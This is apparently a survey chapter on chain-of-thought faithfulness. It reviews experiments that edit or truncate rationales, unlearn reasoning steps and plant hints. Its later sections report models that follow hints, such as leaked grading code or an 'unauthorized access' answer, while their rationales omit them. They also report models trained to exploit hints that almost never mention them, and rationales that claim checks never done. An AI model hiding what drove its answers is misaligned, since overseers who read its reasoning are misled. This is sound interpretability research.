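Huang and Wang also read the models' outputs to see how reasoning could lead to wrong labels in easy cases. In clearly positive reviews, models with thinking on often looked for something negative, such as a weak subplot, and weighed it against the praise. Huang and Wang call this over-deliberation. It occasionally changed a correct label to a wrong one, though they don't say how often. The same approach helped with the 27 emotions, where the difference between disappointment and sadness can depend on a small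 detail.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, where Qwen3 models judged which of two responses was better, with thinking on and off. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check a calculation or a program. It was redundant when the better response was obvious, and harmful when it brought in irrelevant considerations.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether prompts were safe, stopped the reasoning after each token, and measured the probability of each label. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. The average probability across all false alarms also rose steadily. Some of that rise was inevitable because they had selected cases that ended in a false alarm, but the single case still shows a model moving from a correct label to a wrong one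 as it wrote.

A case like this is evidence that the rationale affected the answer, since a model that ignored its rationale would have kept its first label. Losses can therefore be more informative than a zero gain about whether answers depend on rationales. They don't establish this dependence for a whole task, because thinking mode may change a model's behavior in other ways too.

### Newer models

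Results from later in 2026 are mixed in much the same way. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked models whether strings of letters were palindromes, a task that seems suited to working step by step. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2% of the time with thinking off and 88.6% with it on. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on tasks where it was already close to perfect.

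*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had three models predict how individual people had answered surveys. Thinking changed the models' accuracy by no more than 2 points and made them take 3 to 21 times as long. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default setting and again with about four times as much reasoning. It agreed with the reference grades 84% of the time in both runs. But GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

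Breaking a decision into parts doesn't reliably help either. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) tried this for hate speech by asking separate questions about elements of the definition, such as whether the text was intentional. On one test, the share of hateful texts that one model caught fell from 76% to 17%, because a wrong answer to any question could keep a text from being labeled hateful.

None of these results covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, whose reasoning customers can't turn off.

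### What a zero gain shows

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 messages and gets 900 right whether or not it writes a rationale. On average, then, it did not need to write the rationale to find the right label.

The total can stay the same even when individual answers change. The text might have corrected 40 errors and introduced 40 others. In the proof-grading test, extra reasoning changed ten of Gemini's 200 decisions but left the total the same.

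A model may be able to reason and still show no gain from writing a rationale. The task may not require reasoning, or the model may do the necessary steps in a single pass without writing them down. On a larger set of 1,037 law school admission questions, thinking raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy by 3.9 points on logical reasoning but only 0.2 on reading comprehension. Someone who had tested only reading comprehension might have concluded that the model's reasoning was only imitation.

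A lack of gain from rationales also doesn't show that the label came from a crude cue. If the shop's model filed every message containing "charged" under Billing, it would show no gain on ordinary messages, but neither would a model that correctly identified who had paid for what. The two models would differ on messages where the cue and the meaning point to different labels, such as "My headphones will not stay charged".

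If a model gives the same label with and without a rationale, the rationale may still affect its answer. The model might use the rationale to reach a label it would have reached anyway. Testing this requires editing the rationale to see whether the label changes, or using a probe to see whether the label was already determined before the model started writing.

### When to ask for a rationale

When the categories are few and clear, such as news topics or positive and negative reviews, a sensible default is to ask for the label directly, with a few examples in the prompt. A chain of thought is more likely to be worthwhile when the categories are numerous and similar, when the intended meaning differs from the literal one, or when the label depends on a calculation. Training a classifier to write rationales calls for the same care, since training with rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of 18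 tasks in the study by Zhu and colleagues.

The best way to find out whether rationales improve accuracy is to test them on one's own data, with enough items. On 200 items, a gain of 2 points is a net difference of only four items, which is never strong evidence. On 1,000 items, the same gain could come from 40 items that are right only with a rationale and 20 that are right only without one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time.

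Accuracy may not be the right measure when false alarms must be rare. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning raised overall accuracy at detecting unsafe text, but it also made the models very confident in their mistakes, so a stricter threshold no longer filtered them out. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of safe texts, a classifier based on Llama-3-8B caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Combining the scores from both modes recovered most of the benefits of each.

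Another option is to reserve reasoning for difficult items. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) recommends starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a failure, but this requires a reliable way to detect failures, which classification seldom offers. A model's confidence can sometimes be used instead. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's confident labels and sent the rest to a language model. This did at least as well as using the language model for everything, at a quarter to half of the cost. However, the reliability of confidence has to be checked for each task. When Jev judged empathy in conversations, even its most confident labels were right only 38% of the time, about the same as always choosing the most common label.

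If the reasons are only for a person to read, the prompt can specify that they come after the label. Because the model has already given its answer by then, the reasons cannot lead it away from a correct answer or help it reach one.

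## Changing the rationale to see whether the answer changes

A model can be equally accurate with and without rationales and still base many of its answers on them. Researchers test for this reliance more directly by changing a rationale, having the model answer again, and counting how often the answer changes.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested four ways of changing the rationales of a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant. The model is old now, but later researchers still use these experimental designs. For each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, the model wrote 100 rationales, which averaged four sentences. In one algebra question, 30% of a people called Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3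 and correctly answered that 7.2% of Huhulians own at least four.

The researchers cut each rationale off before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked for the answer immediately, to see how much of the rationale the model needed. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the full rationale, the remaining sentences probably made no difference.

They also had a second model rewrite one sentence to contain an error, and the first model continued from there. In the Huhulian example, the second model changed 24% to 20%. The first model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the closest option, although the original answer of 7.2% is slightly closer.

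The other two changes test whether something besides the meaning of the text helps the model. A model's choice of words might encode useful information, so the researchers had another model, which could not see the question, reword the beginning of each rationale. Accuracy hardly changed. The extra computation that more text allows might also help on its own, so they replaced rationales with strings of dots. The dots did not raise accuracy on any task and slightly lowered it on two.

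The dots are weaker evidence than the rewording, because this model was not trained to use them. But Zhu and colleagues trained a model on blank rationales, and it also did no better than one trained only on answers.

### Scoring dependence

Lanham and colleagues summarize the cutting test with a score called the area over the curve. At each cut point, they find the share of answers that match the answer given after the full rationale. The score is the area above the curve of these shares. It is 0 if cutting the rationale never changes an answer, and it is higher when more answers change and when they still change at late cut points.

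Here are two invented tasks with four-sentence rationales. The columns give the share of answers that stay the same.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a news topic | 88% | 92% | 95% | 98% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Solving a word problem | 30% | 45% | 60% | 85% | 100% | 0.36 |

For news topics, 12, 8, 5, 2 and 0% of answers change. Averaging each neighboring pair gives 10, 6.5, 3.5 and 1, and the average of those is 5.25%, or about 0.05. For word problems, 70, 55, 40, 15 and 0% of answers change. The pairs average 62.5, 47.5, 27.5 and 7.5, and the average of those is 36.25%, or about 0.36. When rationales differ in length, Lanham and colleagues calculate a score for each length and average the scores, giving more weight to the more common lengths.

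The number of possible answers limits the score. Suppose a model guesses at random until it reads the last of four sentences. With five options, its guesses match its final answer 20% of the time, and the score is 0.70. With two labels, they match half the time, and the score is 0.44. A score of 0.30 is therefore stronger evidence that the answer depends on the rationale in a two-label classification task than in a five-option algebra test.

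### Dependence by task and model size

The table lists Lanham and colleagues' tasks in order of the model's accuracy without a rationale.

| Task | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
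| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The gain in accuracy from rationales does not predict how much the answers depend on them. Rationales raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, but answers depended on them more there than on any other task except algebra. Rationales lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, but answers depended on them more there than on any of the science tasks. A zero gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model's answers do not depend on its rationales.

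Models depend more on a rationale when they are less accurate without one, and the correlation is almost perfect. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model may rely more on its rationale when it can't do the task without it. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, though. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a rationale, so removing the rationale could change at most about 8% of its answers. Other classification tasks on which a model already does well will also have low dependence scores, whether or not the model uses its rationale.

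Larger models generally depended less on their rationales. Lanham and colleagues compared model sizes by counting how often a model's answer differed with and without the whole rationale. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Models smaller than 13 billion gained little or nothing from rationales, perhaps because they could not use them.

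The models showed a similar pattern when they added 2 to 16 numbers. Answers changed less often for larger models and more often for harder sums. How much a model depends on its rationale therefore varies with how difficult the task is for that model, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to current models.

### Objections to editing

An edit can produce text that the model would never have written, so some answers may change because the text is strange. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of their inserted mistakes were plausible, so up to 20% may not have been. Cutting a rationale short also forces the model to answer immediately, which by itself lowered accuracy in Lei and colleagues' tests.

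Harmless edits, such as rewording a rationale, show how often the label changes even when the content stays the same. Suppose the shop's model changes its label for 4% of messages when it writes a fresh rationale, for 6% when someone rewords the rationale, and for 60% when someone swaps in a rationale about a late parcel. The 54-point difference between rewording and swapping is a reasonable estimate of how often the content matters, whereas without the harmless edits the estimate would be 60%.

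An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the text or noticed the mistake, as in the apple problem. If it writes "wait, 23 − 20 is 3", it clearly read the step. If it corrects the number silently, the text looks the same as if the model had never used that step. Lanham and colleagues' score counts both cases as a lack of dependence.

A changed answer may mean only that the model normally works out the answer from the question, without using its rationale, but abandons that answer when the text argues for a different one. The table above offers some support for this explanation. Inserting a mistake gave a higher score than cutting the text on all eight tasks, including those on which the model rarely needed a rationale. Randomness may explain some of the gap, because the model wrote a new continuation after each mistake and would sometimes have reached a different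 answer anyway.

Cutting the text avoids this problem because it adds no false statements. The two tests also rank the tasks in nearly the same order, so obedience probably doesn't explain the differences between tasks, though it may still inflate the scores for inserted mistakes.

Even cutting the rationale short can't show whether a model uses the steps or only copies the conclusion. Lanham and colleagues note that the model almost always stated its answer in the last few sentences of the rationale. If the final answer changes when those sentences are cut, the earlier steps may still have had no effect.

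### Removing a step from the model

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, argue that editing the text is the wrong intervention. A model can fill in a deleted step from what it learned in training. Their method therefore changes the model:

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer, and the researchers split the rationale into sentences.
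2. For each sentence, they train a separate copy of the model to make that sentence less likely. They adjust only a part of the network that earlier research had linked to stored facts.
3. They ask each copy the original question, with no rationale. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful, and they count the whole rationale as faithful if at least one step is.

They also score each step by how much the probability of the original answer falls when the model unlearns that step. Suppose the shop's model gives "Product fault" a probability of 0.80 when it labels the headphones message directly. If the probability drops to 0.35 after the model unlearns "A battery that loses its charge is faulty", the step scores 0.45.

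The result is meaningful only if the training weakens the step without damaging much else. For Llama-3-8B on ARC Challenge, the probability of the target steps fell by 43% on average. The altered copies answered 98.3% of a set of unrelated questions the same way as before, and their accuracy on a general exam was 63.8%, down from 63.9%.

Tutek and colleagues tested four models on four multiple-choice datasets and found that making a model unlearn one step of its rationale often changed its answer. The altered models also wrote rationales that supported different answers. People who judged the steps did not find the influential ones especially convincing as explanations.

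Tutek and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on faithfulness. If the answer doesn't change, the training may have failed to remove the right information, the model may have had another valid route to the answer, or the rationale may have been unfaithful.

The altered copies aren't given the rationale, so the test shows whether the information in a step also supports the model's direct answer, not whether the model uses what it writes. As *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) explains, this limits the test to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a rationale. Deleting the whole rationale has no effect on the answers to these questions, so each method covers cases that the other can't.

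An answer can also depend on a step for reasons that the rationale doesn't give. Liu and colleagues measure how much earlier steps help predict each later step and the answer. They then separate the part that comes from steps that logically support that later step or answer. If earlier steps provide 2 nats of information about the answer, and 1.5 come from the supporting steps, the rationale leaves a quarter of the dependence unexplained. On math and multi-step factual questions, models were more uncertain when the unexplained share for the answer was larger. That share was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right.

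### Worked examples with bad reasoning

Another group of experiments changes the worked examples in a prompt. These experiments test what a model learns from someone else's rationales, not whether it uses its own, although the results can seem to show that the content of reasoning hardly matters.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, wrote worked examples with correct answers but invalid reasoning. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid version adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. The researchers gave such examples to InstructGPT and tested it on grade-school math and two-step factual questions.

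| Worked examples in the prompt | Math accuracy | Score on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Steps about something else | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that invalid examples kept over 80 to 90% of the performance, but that includes what the model could do without any reasoning. Invalid examples kept a smaller share of the improvement, though still most of it. In math, valid examples added 33.1 points and invalid ones added 24.1, or 73% as much. On factual questions, the share was 76%.

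The model's own rationales explain much of this result. When it answered correctly after seeing invalid examples, its steps were almost always sound. The examples apparently prompted it to write relevant steps in a sensible order, and it could already do the arithmetic. When the examples were off-topic, its rationales were often irrelevant too, in 15 of the 20 cases that Wang and colleagues checked.

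Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, tested the same idea on 23 harder tasks with Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code. One of their invalid examples includes the claim that "not not True" means "not True" because English does not permit multiple negatives. On average, Codex did nearly as well with invalid examples as with valid ones, and better than with examples that gave only answers, although results varied greatly between tasks.

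While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that supposedly valid examples from earlier research contained errors on at least three tasks. One example gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123. Invalid examples had even less effect on later models. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that they barely changed the accuracy of ChatGPT or GPT-4.

### Why noisy examples do harm

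Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, found much more harm from bad examples. They kept the correct steps and answers in the examples but added sentences. Some were true but irrelevant, such as a list of the Earth's five oceans in the middle of a sum. Others were relevant but wrong, such as "5 + 9 = 14" in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy, averaged over three amounts of noise.

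| Task | Clean examples | Irrelevant sentences | Wrong sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding in base 9 | 46.4% | 32.1% | 13.1% |
| Adding in base 11 | 23.9% | 14.5% | 8.1% |
| Turning commands into action codes | 32.7% | 25.4% | 26.0% |
| Working out family relations | 45.7% | 42.7% | 32.8% |

With the most wrong sentences, accuracy in base 9 fell to 6.0%.

The most likely explanation for the difference between the studies is how well the model could already do the task. InstructGPT could do grade-school arithmetic, so it mainly needed the examples to show the format. GPT-3.5 had probably seen little addition in base 9 and had to learn the procedure from the examples. A wrong step among correct ones would then look like part of that procedure. Wang and colleagues' results for Flan-PaLM fit this explanation. That model had trained on rationales for both kinds of question, and none of the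 changes to the examples affected it much.

A model that can already do a task may still be misled by a worked example. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that reasoning models often treat an example as equivalent to a new question if the two share a lot of wording, and then copy the example's steps and sometimes its conclusion.

This is consistent with the finding that answers can depend heavily on the text a model itself writes. A model may learn only a format from its examples and then use that format to do a real calculation. In the chocolate problem, it could ignore the example's reasoning and still need to write down 74 before subtracting 35.

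### Training on the wrong rationales

Invalid examples in a prompt don't change the model itself, but training can. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some learned to write only the path. Others learned to precede the path with a record of a standard search method, listing each square the method considered and its distance from the start. In a "swapped" version of the training data, every maze came with the record for a different maze.

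On mazes without loops, the model trained only on paths solved 10.0% of test cases, the one trained on correct records solved 79.9%, and the one trained on swapped records solved 83.3%. The gap was much larger on cave-like mazes, where the model trained on swapped records solved 89.1% and the one trained on correct records solved 56.2%. A program checked every record, and none written by the models trained on swapped records was valid.

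Training on correct records did not guarantee valid records either. Of the correct solutions to cave-like mazes, 81.1% followed a valid record. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths then raised accuracy on these mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct solutions with valid records fell to 43.4%.

The swapped records did not describe the solution, so the model may instead have learned to use the extra computation while it wrote them, or the long records may have helped it learn during training. In mixes of swapped and correct records, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped a small share and rose again as they swapped most of them. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness, which might also help explain why a few wrong steps among correct ones hurt performance so much in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

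The result is much weaker for a model already trained on language. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on records written in plain English. On mazes without loops, it solved 99.7% after training on paths alone, 100% with correct records and 98.0% with swapped records. On a related type of maze not in its training data, it solved 78.2% after training on paths alone, 99.3% with correct records and 76.6% with swapped records.

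Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main finding, because training on swapped records did far better than no training. But training on paths alone did at least as well, so the swapped records added nothing. Correct records added 21 points on the new mazes, so content clearly mattered there, although on one type of cave-like maze even correct records did worse than paths alone.

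### Giving the rationale to another model

If a rationale contains useful reasoning, a different model should be able to use it. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning that Travels* with three stronger and four weaker open reasoning models. Like Roytburg and colleagues, they gave the weaker models increasingly long openings of each reasoning trace, in ten steps. The weaker model either had to answer immediately or could continue the reasoning first.

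With the full trace, the weaker models came close to the stronger ones. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME (a high-school math competition), 0.46 on a multiple-choice exam and 3.63 on logic puzzles. One of the weaker models solved only 16% of the AIME problems by itself, while the stronger ones solved 70 to 84%.

Much of this success came from copying. When the weaker models had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the answer appeared in the trace. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before the answer appeared, so the unfinished traces contained something else useful. Cheng and colleagues had a language model classify 494 of these unfinished traces. About half gave a general approach, and the rest gave concrete progress, such as an equation. The labels are rough, since 42 of the 50 checked by hand were confirmed.

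This affects how to interpret the cutting test on long traces. If a model must answer immediately, the early part of a trace can look useless even when it contains half of the solution. Letting the model continue allows it to build on the early steps, but it may then solve the problem without using them. Comparing the results with runs that start without those steps helps to show whether the steps contributed.

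The exam results are closer to those expected in classification. Even when the weaker models had to answer immediately, 64% of their first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the trace. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of this to what the weaker models already knew. When a task has only a few possible answers and the second model can often choose correctly by itself, successful transfer is weak evidence about the rationale. It also never shows whether the model that wrote the trace relied on it.

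### Calculating the answer from the rationale

Another approach is to make the answer depend on the rationale by design. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write a graph in which each node is a number or an operation on earlier nodes. A program then carries out the operations to produce the answer. Changing a number used to compute the answer therefore changes the answer, unless the operations cancel out the change.

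This approach suits some tasks much better than others. On grade-school problems with redefined arithmetic operations, the models averaged 35%, compared with 8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On competition math, they averaged 19%, compared with 61% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a task such as sorting customer messages, it is unclear what the operations would be.

In a separate experiment, the models also stated an answer after the graph. Senatorov and colleagues found that the models tended to derive this answer from the graph. The training had explicitly rewarded agreement between the graph and the stated answer. Even when a program calculates the answer, a model could work out the answer first and then choose a graph that produces it.

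## Checking whether a rationale mentions what changed the answer

A model's answer can depend on its rationale even when the rationale omits something that influenced both. Suppose a remark in the prompt pushes a model toward one option, and the model writes an argument for that option and bases its answer on the argument. Editing the argument would change the answer, but someone reading the argument would not learn about the remark. Researchers look for such omissions by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the rationale mentions it.

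### How the test works

Chua and Evans (2025) give a clear example in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* They asked a model which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. It correctly chose Mississippian. When they added that a Stanford professor thought the answer was Hohokam, it switched to Hohokam. One rationale for the new answer included "I should respect the professor's choice". Another attributed the temple mounds to the Hohokam and did not mention the professor.

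The full test has five steps:

1. Ask each question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases where the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Count the rationales in those cases that mention the hint. Chua and Evans were strict about this and did not count a rationale that only repeated the hint's words without describing its effect.
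5. Correct for answers that would have moved anyway.

The last step matters because models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason. In Chua and Evans' tests this happened 1 to 5% of the time, while hints typically moved 10 to 30% of a reasoning model's answers. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a correction that epidemiologists also use:

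R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is how often the model gives the hinted answer with the hint, p₀ is how often it does so without the hint, and R is the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint must have influenced.

Suppose the shop's model files none of 1,000 messages under Delivery. Someone adds the note "A colleague thinks this is about delivery" to each one, and 200 labels change to Delivery. When the model sorts the messages again without the note, 30 labels change to Delivery. Then p₁ is 0.20, p₀ is 0.03 and R is 0.85, so the note influenced at least 170 of the 200 labels. If 51 of the 200 rationales mention the colleague, the raw rate is 25.5% and the corrected rate is 51/170, or 30%. The note may also have influenced some labels that would have changed anyway, so the true rate is between 25.5% and 30%.

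A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often rationales mention the hint. If the hint changes 40 answers and 10 of the rationales for them mention it, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 14% to 40%. At the switching rates that Chua and Evans saw, getting 40 changed answers takes roughly 130 to 400 questions.

### From ordinary models to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong. Their rationales argued for the wrong answers and never mentioned the ordering. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

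A follow-up, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), checked 1,040 answers that matched a planted bias. For most kinds of bias, no rationale mentioned it. Even when the prompt openly suggested an answer, GPT-3.5's rationales mentioned the suggestion only 4% of the time.

Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with ordinary models on MMLU exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning models were more likely to describe its effect in their rationales. The table shows how often each model did so.

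| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the right option in the examples, and beside one option in the question | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| "Are you sure?" after the first answer | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

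DeepSeek's ordinary model described the effect of the professor's opinion only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1. Chua and Evans suggest that training explains part of this gap. Developers often train ordinary models with a second model that scores the whole response, and that model may give a lower score to a rationale that defers to a professor. R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers. To test this idea, Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of rationales, and it gave higher scores to the ones that left out the hint. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for scoring models that the researchers could not access.

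### Anthropic's 2025 study

In April 2025, Anthropic reported lower rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, using six kinds of hint. Four were fairly neutral: a suggested answer, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a visual mark, and an answer inside what looked like the question's metadata. The other two were more troubling, leaked grading code and a note that the model had gained "unauthorized access" to the correct answer. Some hints pointed to the right option and others to a wrong one.

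On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 in 39%. For prompts like the one about unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

The rationales that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to keep the text short. The models also seemed to mention the hint less often on harder questions, which usually need longer reasoning, and this could explain some of the difference in length. Whatever the cause, a long, detailed rationale is no more likely to be complete.

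Anthropic expected a model to mention hints more often if it relied more on its written reasoning, so it trained Claude further with reinforcement learning on hard math and coding problems, with rewards based on the final result. The mention rate at first rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, relative to the starting rates. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

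In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched planted hints. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In an example based on a medical question, the hint pointed to fish as a cause of cancer, and the model argued at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

The reward depended only on the answer, so nothing in the training encouraged the models to mention the hint. The experiment shows that an influence can determine nearly every answer even though the rationales almost never mention it. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, where prompts rarely contain the answer.

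### Reversed questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found omissions without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. A model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong once, and if it does so consistently, something other than the facts is probably influencing it.

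In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in one rationale it correctly explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one rationale, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks plausible by itself, but the model applied a different standard in each.

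The researchers tested 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points
- the model leaned toward yes or toward no, by at least 5 points, across all questions of the same kind
- the question with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean

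| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 0.04% |

The last figure represents only two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the questions were still ambiguous after filtering, so ambiguity alone could explain the rates in the bottom three rows but not the 13%. On the other hand, the 50-point threshold misses weaker leanings, and the test detects only influences that push a model toward yes or no.

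Another possible explanation is that the order of the names affects which facts a model recalls. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the facts differed between the two rationales but the style of argument didn't. For example, the same film was given two release dates. In about 18%, only the argument changed, which differences in recall can't explain. Both figures are medians across eight models. Tests of the models' activations also suggest that the leaning is partly present before the rationale begins.

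Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more unfaithful pairs with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens than with 1,024. With the smaller budget it often declined to answer because it lacked information, while with the larger one it sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for what they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts, using problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition. They kept only correct answers and searched the rationales for clearly illogical steps that the model presented as sound. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upward, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. In a separate conversation, the same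 model judged that step invalid.

For all three developers tested, the reasoning model took fewer such shortcuts than the ordinary one. An expert could find these steps by checking whether the reasoning is sound, but that check would not reveal the rationale's failure to mention the professor. The steps are unfaithful because the text reports an examination that does not appear in it. The model may have guessed or remembered the answer, but the experiment doesn't show which.

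### What counts as a mention

Later studies of models with public weights found much higher mention rates than Anthropic did. *Lie to Me* gave 12 reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of hint and collected 10,276 cases where a written hint had changed the answer. The mention rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. For DeepSeek R1 it was 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Anthropic found. The hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and R1 may have changed.

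The share of rationales found to mention the hint also varies greatly with the judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three judges on the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found mentions in 74.4%. A second method, which passed the cases without a keyword match to a panel of three language models, found them in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found them in 69.7%. The gap between the last two judges depends heavily on the kind of hint.

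| Hint | Keywords, then three models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The two judges agreed on whether the rationale mentioned the professor's opinion in 56.5% of cases. Given how often each found a mention, they would have agreed in about 53.7% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06. The panel method found a mention and Sonnet did not in 883 cases, while the opposite happened in only two. Most of the 883 rationales probably referred to the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason.

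The choice of judge can also change a model's rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet. Young did not compare the judges with human labels, so the study can't show which one is right. Anyone running this test should report two rates, one for rationales that mention the hint at all and one for those that present it as a reason.

The result also depends on which text the judge reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined models' reasoning and final replies separately. Among 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint, 55.4% had words related to the hint in the reasoning but not in the reply, 32.4% had them in both, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the reply. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained such words 93% of the time, but its replies never did.

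The keyword search was crude because it counted words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up by accident in thousands of words of reasoning. The true gap may therefore be smaller, but it is large enough to matter to anyone who sees only a reply. Some of what the reply omits may appear in the reasoning.

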